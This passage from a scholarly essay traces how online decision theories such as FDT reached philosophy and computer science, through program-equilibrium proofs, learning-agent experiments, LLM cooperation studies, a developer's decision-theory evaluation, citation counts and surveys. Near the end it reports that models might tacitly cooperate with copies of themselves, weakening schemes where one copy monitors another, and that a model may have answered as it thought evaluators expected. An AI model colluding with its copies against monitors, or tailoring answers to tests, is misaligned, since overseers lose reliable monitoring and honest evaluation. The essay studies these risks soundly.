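The proposal is also said to have an advantage over MacAskill's Global CDT. Suppose that counterfactual mugging uses a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of π, instead of a coin. Once the agent learns that the digit has gone against her, she knows she could never have won the $10,000. Global CDT therefore gives her no reason to pay, whereas the great commitment still covers the case.

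The writer calls the great commitment tautologically good. That is plausible for future predictions, since a commitment made today can affect a predictor who studies the agent tomorrow. But it can't affect a prediction made yesterday, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to extend the commitment to predictions already made. The writer answers that hardly anyone has predicted people's past selves closely enough for this to matter. This is less convincing for software, since copies of a program may already be running when it makes the commitment.

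The agent in front of the bomb also still has to decide whether to keep her commitment. In his reply to Gauthier, Parfit rejected the kind of argument on which she should keep it because it was good to make. The writer, who mostly sides with the LessWrong view, thinks the new framing fails because nobody can explain why taking Left is correct without asking metaphysical questions, such as whether a choice can change the past.

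### What remains in dispute

Separating the questions removes some of the conflict about which machines to build, but the two sides still disagree about what the person in front of the bomb should do. In the 2019 discussion, the reader sympathetic to CDT said that it sometimes recommends that people stop following it, but he thought it a more serious fault that FDT sometimes recommends an act that is certain to make things worse. He could support this judgment only with his intuition. He added that philosophers don't usually reject utilitarianism merely because people who calculate utilities all day do less good. Another participant wondered whether any criterion could have all the properties people want, by analogy with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can.

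Another disagreement, over what an agent controls, arises even without bombs or freak errors. Carlsmith imagines two copies of a deterministic program, light-years apart, that receive exactly the same inputs. He argues that each can in effect write on the other's whiteboard, and he finds this extremely weird. *Notes on Can You Control the Past* replies that much of the weirdness comes from a faulty framing. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing follows once the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A causal decision theorist can accept that they share a procedure and still deny that this gives the agent any influence over a prediction already made.

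FDT's defenders also have not agreed on which earlier beliefs an agent should use to judge her policies. Demski asked in 2021 how much information those beliefs should include, and whether realistic agents have a single starting point or only a series of roughly coherent beliefs. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate supplies the starting point. Outside such puzzles, an engineer building an updateless agent would have to choose one herself.

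## Theorems and experiments in computer science

Computer scientists can build the reliable predictors and exact copies of an agent that philosophers have to stipulate, because programs can read each other's code. Experimenters can also measure how these programs behave. Game theorists, MIRI's researchers and machine-learning researchers have all published on such programs, so their papers are a good place to look for ideas that have passed between these communities.

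### Programs that read each other's code

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz published *Program Equilibrium* in 2004. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. A computer runs each program with the text of both as input, then carries out the acts they return. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

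Suppose both players hand in a program with two instructions:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each player wins $1,000,000. A player who submits any other program makes her opponent's program defect, so she can win at most $1,000. Tennenholtz's general result is, roughly, that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself. J. V. Howard had described a self-recognising program earlier, in 1988.

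A follower of CDT has good reason to hand in the cooperative program, because the text a player hands in causes the other program's behaviour. Cooperating this way therefore doesn't require a new decision theory. But the equilibrium is fragile, because both programs defect if one player's copy contains an extra space.

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev suggested on LessWrong that programs could search for proofs about each other instead of comparing texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by LaVictoire, Yudkowsky, Christiano and three others, developed the idea after a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Its main example is FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

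When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate anyway. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. With □ again standing for "it is provable that", the programs' code guarantees that

A is true exactly when □B is true, and B is true exactly when □A is true.

The argument then has five steps:

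1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable.
2. Then A is provable and B is provable, since each follows from "A and B".
3. The first program therefore finds a proof of B and cooperates, and the second finds a proof of A and cooperates. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system in which they search can prove the conclusion of step 3.
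5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B" itself. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different languages and search for proofs in different orders, as long as each has the property stated above. In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led a program to take the smaller bill.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because it never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate as long as its formal system proves only truths. However, it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would win $1,000 more. PrudentBot, a second program, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system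 for the extra proof. FairBot defects against a constant defector only if its search finds no proof of cooperation, and proving that the search will fail requires assuming that the original system is consistent, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove about itself.

These programs search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch later proved a version of the result for searches with a length limit, published in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In the same year, Caspar Oesterheld published a method in *Theory and Decision* that needs no proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs start a chain of simulations within simulations, which ends when one of them happens to cooperate without simulating, after about 1/ε levels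 on average. Each level above copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε.

Ideas in this line of work passed from academia to MIRI and back. The 2014 paper, subtitled "Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic", took the program equilibrium framework from Tennenholtz, and academic journals then published work that built on MIRI's. But FairBot doesn't solve FDT's main problem, which is logical counterfactuals. It doesn't need them because it never compares what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected. Its programmer has already decided which outcome it should aim for.

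### A bet that costs causal decision theorists money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2021) is by two computer scientists, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In the paper's scenario, a seller offers a buyer two closed boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can't randomize his choice in a way she couldn't predict.

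A buyer who follows CDT takes the contents of the boxes as settled. The seller left at most one box empty, so the probability that the first contains money and the probability that the second does add up to at least 1. One of them must be at least 0.5. Buying that box is then worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

He buys it. But the seller will have foreseen his choice three times out of four and left that box empty, so on average he gets

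0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Under EDT, the buyer compares −$0.25 for buying a box with $0 for walking away, so he buys nothing. FDT also recommends buying nothing, because the seller's forecast depends on the buyer's decision procedure. Joyce's remedy for Death in Damascus, in which an agent keeps revising her beliefs about what she will do, doesn't help here. Whatever the buyer believes, the two probabilities add up to at least 1, so one of the boxes always looks worth buying.

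Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they never had a chance at the million and took all the money available. This defense is harder to make for the buyer, who could have kept his money. A causal decision theorist can reply that when the buyer opens an empty box, the other one contains $3, so his mistake was to buy the wrong box. On this view, the average loss of $0.25 is bad news about the box he chose, not a reason against buying.

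This reply is harder to defend in Oesterheld and Conitzer's second case, where CDT itself evaluates buying a box as a loss one day before recommending it. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. He knows that he follows CDT and will buy one on Tuesday, at an average loss of $0.25, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. He loses that money for certain, although he could have kept it by turning down both offers.

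The result resembles earlier arguments in philosophy. The seller, like Death in Gibbard and Harper's example, ensures that whichever option the agent chooses is the worse one, and a series of trades that are each acceptable but together guarantee a loss is a Dutch book. The argument does not rely on subjunctive dependence or any other part of FDT, so it supports the online writers' criticism of CDT but not the theory they propose instead.

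### A diagram with a place for the decision rule

Pearl's causal diagrams have a node for each event. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a second node for each event, which represents the mechanism that produces it. Everitt works at Google DeepMind, and the other two authors were at Imperial College London.

In Newcomb's problem, write D for the agent's act, P for the prediction and U for her payoff. Behind D is her decision rule, R, and behind P is the predictor's method. An arrow runs from R to D. Another runs from R to the predictor's method, which leads to P, and both D and P lead to U. With Obs for what she has observed, the three theories calculate:

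EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

Under EDT, the act is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. Under CDT, setting the act cuts the arrow from R to D, so the act carries no information about the prediction. Under FDT, the agent sets the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

To separate FDT's two differences from CDT, updatelessness and logical dependence, MacDermott and colleagues combine three kinds of dependence with the choice of whether to condition on observations, which gives six theories:

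| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The third column shows that updateless CDT, like FDT, recommends leaving the $1,000 behind when the agent can see the million. It does so because her rule is an ordinary cause of the forecast, assuming she already had the rule when the predictor studied her. Logical dependence therefore isn't what leads FDT to this recommendation. An agent who takes one box when she sees the million, and the $1,000 when she doesn't, wins $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for a follower of standard CDT or EDT.

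Logical dependence explains the difference in the last column. Changing an agent's rule could mean changing how the code compiles in her own machine, which leaves her copy's machine unaffected, or changing how it compiles everywhere, which changes her copy's rule too. Only the second interpretation lets her reason that if she cooperates, her copy will too. In the conversation, Carlsmith had taken FDT to be roughly an updateless CDT, but the two theories give opposite advice about copies.

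The extra nodes also help with agents whose choices no predictor can forecast accurately. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box. An agent may follow the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". If the predictor expects one-boxing, this agent sees the million and takes both boxes, and if she expects two-boxing, the agent takes one, so her forecast is wrong either way. Meacham excluded such agents from his discussion. MacDermott and colleagues instead treat every forecast as a forecast about the agent's *rule*, for instance about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and such a forecast can be right about any agent.

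MacDermott and colleagues then ask how an agent could learn the probabilities each theory requires. Under EDT, the agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what happens to them. Under CDT, it needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole rules at random. For FDT, nobody can yet say what experiment or observation would help, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem" and think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

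They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observations and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, whose definition philosophers question. Defenders of FDT are unlikely to accept this, because the smoking lesion is one of the cases the theory was built to handle.

These university and industry researchers had read both the online and the philosophical literature, and they cited forum posts as they would any other source. They credit Dai's 2009 post for the idea of not updating, Garrabrant's part in the 2021 conversation for an earlier version of their classification, and Yudkowsky and Soares for FDT. They also cite Gauthier and Meacham for the closely related idea of choosing a policy.

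### Learning agents in Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts bring rewards. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied the case where the rewards also depend on a prediction of the program's policy. They proved that a program that learns a value for each act can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose acts are the best available given how the environment responds to that policy. The best policy overall may not be ratifiable, in which case the program cannot settle on it.

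A small version of Newcomb's problem shows why. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. Suppose a program takes one box a fraction p of the time, and the predictor, who can read its policy, forecasts one-boxing at the same rate. The program averages $10 × p in rounds where it takes one box and $10 × p + $1 in rounds where it takes both. It learns that taking both is better and takes both more and more often, until it wins $1 a round. If it had always taken one box, it would have won $10 a round. Demski and Garrabrant's security guard example illustrates the same danger of learning from random exploration.

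The payoffs come from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different kind of agent. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to include the real world, which contains the agents themselves. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set it out in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without giving them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses.

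Infra-Bayesianism, like UDT, is meant to keep an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. When an observation rules out some possible futures, a Bayesian agent drops them from its calculations, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds their expected value to a running total that it keeps alongside its remaining hypotheses.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has accuracy α, and her chance of forecasting one-boxing is p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward of a policy is then

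10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

At an accuracy of α = 0.9, always taking one box yields $9 and always taking both yields $2. The two strategies yield the same amount at α = 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, and its average reward matched the best possible.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as Aryal and colleagues state, it had nothing to learn. With no competing hypotheses, the worst case was the only case, and any program that compared policies by the formula above would have done equally well. They also claim to outperform classical decision theories, but they ran no agent that followed CDT or EDT in this test. They argue from what those theories recommend, and concede that an EDT agent would also take one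 box. They object that it would do so for the wrong reason, but no simulation can support that objection, since both agents win the same amount.

Another of their experiments does test learning, though without a predictor. A program chooses between two levers, one of which pays $1 about 70% of the time and the other about 30%. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better lever occasionally costs $1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, its median shortfall from the best policy was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent, which prepares for the worst case. When 99% of worlds were safe, a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs fell short by 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent by 39.6.

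The idea came from the online community, and the paper cites its posts. Most of the fifteen authors list a university affiliation, and a workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference accepted the paper.

### Cooperation between similar language models

A language model such as Claude or GPT gets any tendencies it has from training, not from a decision rule that someone wrote into it, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it treats a partner that resembles it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting.

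When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models differed widely:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and less above that |
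| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts at every score |

To describe the most common pattern, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing her strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both are defecting, a player who thinks about cooperating instead expects

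b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b.

In a prisoner's dilemma, let b be the probability a player assigns to the other player matching her switch. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation is worth b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b, which beats the 1 she gets by defecting if b is above one half. If both are cooperating, switching to defection is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 she gets by cooperating under the same condition. At b = 0, the definition of equilibrium is the standard Nash one, in which each player assumes that the others won't switch. At b = 1, players act as EDT recommends against an exact copy.

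The models' written reasoning fits this account. The models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and seldom by the total for both players. As the score rose, more answers argued that similar reasoners will make the same choice, up to 96% of them. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT does, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence.

But some of the cooperation has no basis in any of the theories. In another round of tests, Kundu and colleagues told five models what the score was based on. It made little difference whether the source was moral dilemmas, personality tests or questions about Newcomb-like problems. When the score measured only agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that it meant nothing, and at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Matching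 coin tosses are no evidence about what the other player will choose, so followers of EDT and FDT would both ignore them. The models seem to have responded to the word "similar" as much as to any link between the two decisions.

Scores based on the models' real answers produced very different results. On a scale from 1 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation, the average payoff was about 1.73 when the score measured how often two models agreed on moral questions, 1.43 when it used Newcomb-like problems, and 1.02 when it used a very hard academic exam on which their answers seldom matched. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher similarity ratings, and the payoff rose to 1.62.

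These experiments measure what models do, and Kundu and colleagues say in a footnote that the experiments are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent should reason this way. A causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as only a correlation will defect whatever the score. Kundu and colleagues trace the idea to EDT, to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" of the 1980s and to work by the economist John Roemer. FDT appears in a single footnote, as the possibility that two agents' acts are logically linked. Hofstadter wrote long before LessWrong existed, so most of this paper's theory does not depend on the forum.

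### What language models recommend, and a developer's test

Researchers also study language models by asking them about decision problems. Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for this purpose in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, the set, now called DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test *capability*, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 test *attitude*, for example by asking whether the model itself would take one box.

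The 2024 study found that models that answered more capability questions correctly also tended to favor EDT on attitude questions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since repeated the test on its own models. Kundu and colleagues quote the same finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports pre-release tests, confirms the finding for newer models. It also found that both capability and agreement with EDT rise when a model uses more computation to answer.

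It would be a mistake to read this as the cleverest models having discovered that EDT is correct. The attitude questions sort answers by whether they fit EDT or CDT and have no separate label for FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of them. Anthropic therefore looked at what Mythos 5 wrote while working on the questions. At the highest effort setting, it mentioned FDT in a majority of its answers. In 102 of them, it worked out what FDT or a related theory such as TDT or UDT would recommend:

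| Mythos 5's conclusion about FDT | Answers | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT against CDT | 90 | FDT's recommendation in all 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT against EDT | 12 | FDT's recommendation in 10 |

Anthropic suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT, which looks like EDT on these questions. Only the twelve answers in the second row can distinguish between the two explanations. No expert has labelled the questions for FDT, so the sorting of those answers depends on the model's own view of what FDT recommends.

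One of the published answers raises a further doubt. Mythos 5 was given a version of XOR blackmail with larger sums, in which paying costs $100 million and the scandal would cost $150 million. It refused to pay, reasoning that someone disposed to refuse loses less on average. But it also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, recalled that the paper recommends refusing, and noted the "expected answer". It may have been reporting the literature, or giving the answer it thought the examiner wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have played a part.

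Anthropic argues that a model's decision theory matters to developers because models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without exchanging a message. This could make them easier for other agents to work with, but also make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another. MacDermott and colleagues had raised the same concern three years earlier about safety schemes in which AI systems police each other. Anthropic also cites an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that reinforcement learning may instead favour CDT because it selects the acts that *cause* high reward.

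The evaluation measures a model's tendency, not which theory it ought to follow. It is relevant to the question of transfer because a major AI company tests its models on these problems and cites the FDT preprint alongside Nozick. Mythos 5 also learned the theory, most likely from its training text, so the theory could reach the model without journal publication.

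## Citations, surveys and careers as measures of transfer

Comparing texts shows what particular authors took from each other, but finding out how common such borrowing is requires counting. Researchers usually measure a work's influence by its citations and use surveys to estimate how many people hold a view. For the online decision theories, it is often unclear what citation counts and survey results measure.

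### What a citation total leaves out

FDT has two main papers, and each exists in more than one version. Yudkowsky and Soares posted their preprint on 13 October 2017 and revised it on 22 May 2018, and Neal cites it as a 2018 work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* went online in March 2017 and came out in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, after MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced its acceptance. A database may treat the versions of a paper as separate works and split its citations among them. Adding the two papers' totals, on the other hand, leads to overcounting, because anyone who cites both is counted twice.

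The citations are also hard to divide between philosophy and computer science. Yudkowsky and Soares filed their preprint under artificial intelligence, although they submitted the paper to a philosophy journal. Three of the citing works fit neither category. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which is entirely about FDT, appears under theoretical economics. Neal works in a department of statistics, and Sjölander works at a medical university.

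Citations also tend to credit whoever published an idea last. Sjölander mentions XOR blackmail and cites Levinstein and Soares, but cites nothing by Dai or Yudkowsky, nor the 2015 paper in which Soares and Fallenstein presented the puzzle. Some of the work left no publication to cite. The journal draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as the product of "largely unpublished" dialogue between several collaborators.

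Finally, a citation total includes citations between people in the same group. If one MIRI researcher cites another, no ideas have passed between the forum and the universities. A useful count would record where each citing author worked at the time and whether they had previously written for LessWrong or worked with MIRI.

### Five kinds of citation

A coding scheme is a set of rules for sorting citations by what the citing author does with the work. Five codes are enough here:

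| Code | When it applies | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | The author's argument would be the same without the citation | She knew that the work existed |
| Criticism | She gives a reason why the work is wrong or incomplete | She engaged with at least one of its claims |
| Use of an example | She analyses a puzzle taken from the work | A puzzle passed to her |
| Use of the theory | She calculates what FDT recommends, or builds on its formula | The theory passed to her |
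| Acceptance | She says that FDT is correct | She was persuaded |

One paper can mention a work several times for different reasons, so the coder should code each mention separately. Two people should code the same papers independently, because distinguishing a passing mention from a brief criticism takes judgement.

Only using an example or the theory counts as transfer in the sense defined at the start, and an author can do either without agreeing with FDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses the theory by examining how FDT differs from CDT and EDT and what it implies for the behaviour of FDT agents and of people. MacDermott and colleagues also used the theory when they included FDT in their causal diagrams, though they suggested that updateless EDT would probably work in its place.

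### Two papers from 2026

Neal mentions Yudkowsky and Soares in passing in a footnote to his paper on Newcomb's problem. He writes that advocates of EDT and CDT widely agree on taking both boxes when both are transparent, and he adds in the footnote that some people who follow neither theory, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, would take one. His argument doesn't depend on this mention, and his reference list doesn't include *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

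Neal comes closer to the online writers' subject in a passage that doesn't cite them. He notes that a predictor could forecast an AI's choice perfectly by running a duplicate of it, which is the case they had in mind. He sets this case aside because the standard problem is about human beings and the right choice for an AI may be different.

Neal cites his own 2006 paper and a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the argument that an agent may herself be the predictor's simulation. Both are older than LessWrong, so Neal may not have learned the argument there, even though some readers know it from the forum. His citing a blog post also suggests that he has no general objection to informal sources.

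Sjölander engages with Levinstein and Soares more directly. He quotes their statement that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right while CDT gets them wrong, and objects that they give no formal reason for it. He also objects that they give the agent subjective probabilities without explaining how these relate to objective reality. He makes similar complaints about academic philosophers, Joyce in one case and Christopher Hitchcock in the other, so he isn't holding the MIRI paper to a special standard.

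His other references to their article are passing mentions. He cites it, along with work by Joyce and Hitchcock, for the modern definitions of EDT and CDT, the two theories that Levinstein and Soares reject. He names XOR blackmail but doesn't analyse it. He says that his variable for an agent's decision theory is "similar in spirit" to their variable for her decision algorithm, but he doesn't say that he took the idea from them.

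The resemblance goes further than the citations suggest. Sjölander wants an objective way to compare decision theories, and he imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow the same one, for example through education. He then asks how well people would do on average. In Newcomb's problem, the policy-maker can influence the forecasts as well as the choices, because the predictor may pick up signs of how a person decides. With the usual payoffs, the average under a given theory is

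$1,000 × P(taking both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(forecast of one box),

where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed the theory. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever theory people follow, the averages are the familiar $11,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. If she forecasts one-boxing half the time whatever theory they follow, the averages are $501,000 and $500,000. CDT does better only if moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast by less than 0.001.

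Sjölander never evaluates FDT, but his results imply that, by his measure, it does as well as EDT when a good predictor reads people's reasoning and as well as CDT in the smoking lesion problem. He assumes that the predictor responds in the same way to any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone, so every theory on which everyone takes one box does exactly as well as EDT. FDT is such a theory if the forecast depends on how people decide. He also proves that in the smoking lesion problem, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone act alike, provided people's beliefs are accurate. FDT recommends the same act as CDT there.

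Under his own proposal, personal decision theory, each agent maximises her own expected payoff instead of the population's average. It does better than CDT when smoking is good for some people and bad for others, because each person can make the choice that suits her. But the agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he can't be coded as accepting FDT's answer, let alone FDT itself.

Neal's and Sjölander's papers would each add one to a citation count, although Neal only makes a brief exception for FDT's followers and Sjölander's results have an implication for the theory that he doesn't mention. Two papers can't show how authors usually treat FDT. A proper study would have to classify every paper that cites it by how the paper uses the theory.

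### Encyclopedia entries

Encyclopedias are another possible measure, because their contributors have to decide what a newcomer needs to know. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* is an obvious one to check, since people from other fields use it to learn the basics of a philosophical topic. Sjölander, for instance, cites its general entry on decision theory when introducing the subject.

The encyclopedia has dated editions, and both Neal and Sjölander cite a particular one. A researcher could search successive editions for the first mention of FDT or UDT, and note whether the entry explains the theory or only lists it in the bibliography. An absence would be hard to interpret without knowing how long other theories took to appear. McClennen set out resolute choice at length in 1990, and it is now in an introductory entry, as a commenter told Dai on LessWrong. If resolute choice took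 twenty years to get there, the absence of a theory published in 2017 would show little about what philosophers think of it.

### What philosophers choose in Newcomb's problem

The largest surveys of philosophers' opinions are the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on the second, which put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers. One question was whether they would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give the overall answers, and a LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, separates the specialists:

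| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers in departments comparable to those of 2009, 2020 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists in those departments, 2020 | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |

(The post prints a gap of 58 percentage points for the 48 decision theorists, but its own figures give 52.)

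Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly than other philosophers do, but the groups are small. The 21% who favour one box are ten of 48 people. If the 48 were a random sample from a much larger population of decision theorists, between about 12% and 34% of that population could plausibly be one-boxers.

The 2009 figures look lower for both answers because they include everyone who took the survey. That year, 47% fell under "other", which covered people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. The 2020 percentages leave these people out. In 2020, 714 of the 1,785 philosophers who took part (40%) also skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue, compared with 44 people for the question about theories of ethics.

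It is fairer to compare only the people who chose a side. In 2009, 198 faculty members chose one box and 292 chose two, so one-boxers made up 40% of those who chose. In the comparable departments in 2020, their share was about 39%. LessWrong's writers developed UDT and FDT between the two surveys, so the small change is some evidence against a large effect on philosophers' choices. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one masked by an opposite trend. The 2020 survey also let people endorse more than one answer, unlike the 2009 survey.

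One-boxing is more popular outside philosophy faculties. The 217 philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey split almost evenly, with 40 for one box and 35 for two. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected the polls they could find and saw that professional philosophers generally lean towards two boxes and other groups towards one. Philosophers may change their minds as they study the problem, or two-boxers may be more likely to become decision theorists.

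Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 participants the choice in Newcomb's problem and told them that a computer program had used their earlier answers to predict what they would do. The psychologists also told them that 92% of the people who took one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. In the experiment, 65% of the participants took one box. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar.

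### Why one-boxing doesn't measure acceptance of FDT

The participants of 1992 and the majority of Gardner's correspondents in the 1970s couldn't have taken their answer from FDT, which didn't exist yet. A one-boxer may follow EDT, or she may agree with Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham or Spohn, who each support one-boxing in some form. She may also have no theory and just notice that one-boxers get rich. A survey that asked LessWrong's readers only whether they would take one box or two would be just as hard to interpret, however many chose one box.

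The 2020 survey still gives an upper limit on how many decision theorists accepted FDT. Anyone who accepts FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor models her reasoning, which is how most people understand the problem. So probably no more than about ten of the 48 decision theorists surveyed accepted FDT, and possibly none did.

Asking about the transparent version would remove followers of ordinary EDT, who take both boxes when they can see the million. But FDT isn't the only theory that recommends one-boxing in this version. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which evaluates decision theories by how effectively they bring about what is of ultimate value. When Greene applies this test to dispositions to choose, he gets one-boxing in both versions.

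Three questions together would do better. The table combines the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues compared with the usual answers to the smoking lesion problem:

| Theory | Transparent Newcomb problem | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| EDT | Both boxes | Cooperate | Abstain |
| FDT with updating | Both boxes | Cooperate | Smoke |
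| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect | Smoke |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Each theory has its own combination of answers, so someone who would take one box, cooperate and smoke is at least a plausible supporter of FDT. The remaining confusion comes mainly from the tickle defence. A supporter of updateless EDT who accepts this defence will also smoke, so her answers will match FDT's. The survey should also ask for reasons. It should use descriptions that don't name any theory, since people who know the literature might otherwise give the answer they associate with the theory they like.

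### Nobody, or a significant number?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks probably no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. A reader replying to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* on LessWrong objected to counting only academics, and claimed that "a significant chunk" of the most accomplished philosophers working outside universities accept some version of the theory.

The two claims are compatible because they are about different people, but neither has much support. The blogger cites no source, and the reply gives no names or numbers and doesn't specify who is among the most accomplished. "Some version" could also include updateless EDT, which critics regard as a different theory.

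A survey could show how many people in each group support FDT, but it would have to allow for how people choose their jobs. If philosophers who find FDT convincing are more likely than others to leave universities for AI organisations, few supporters would remain in philosophy departments, however many philosophers the arguments had persuaded. The organisations may also prefer to hire people who already think this way, in which case a high level of support there would show little about how philosophers respond when they first encounter the theory.

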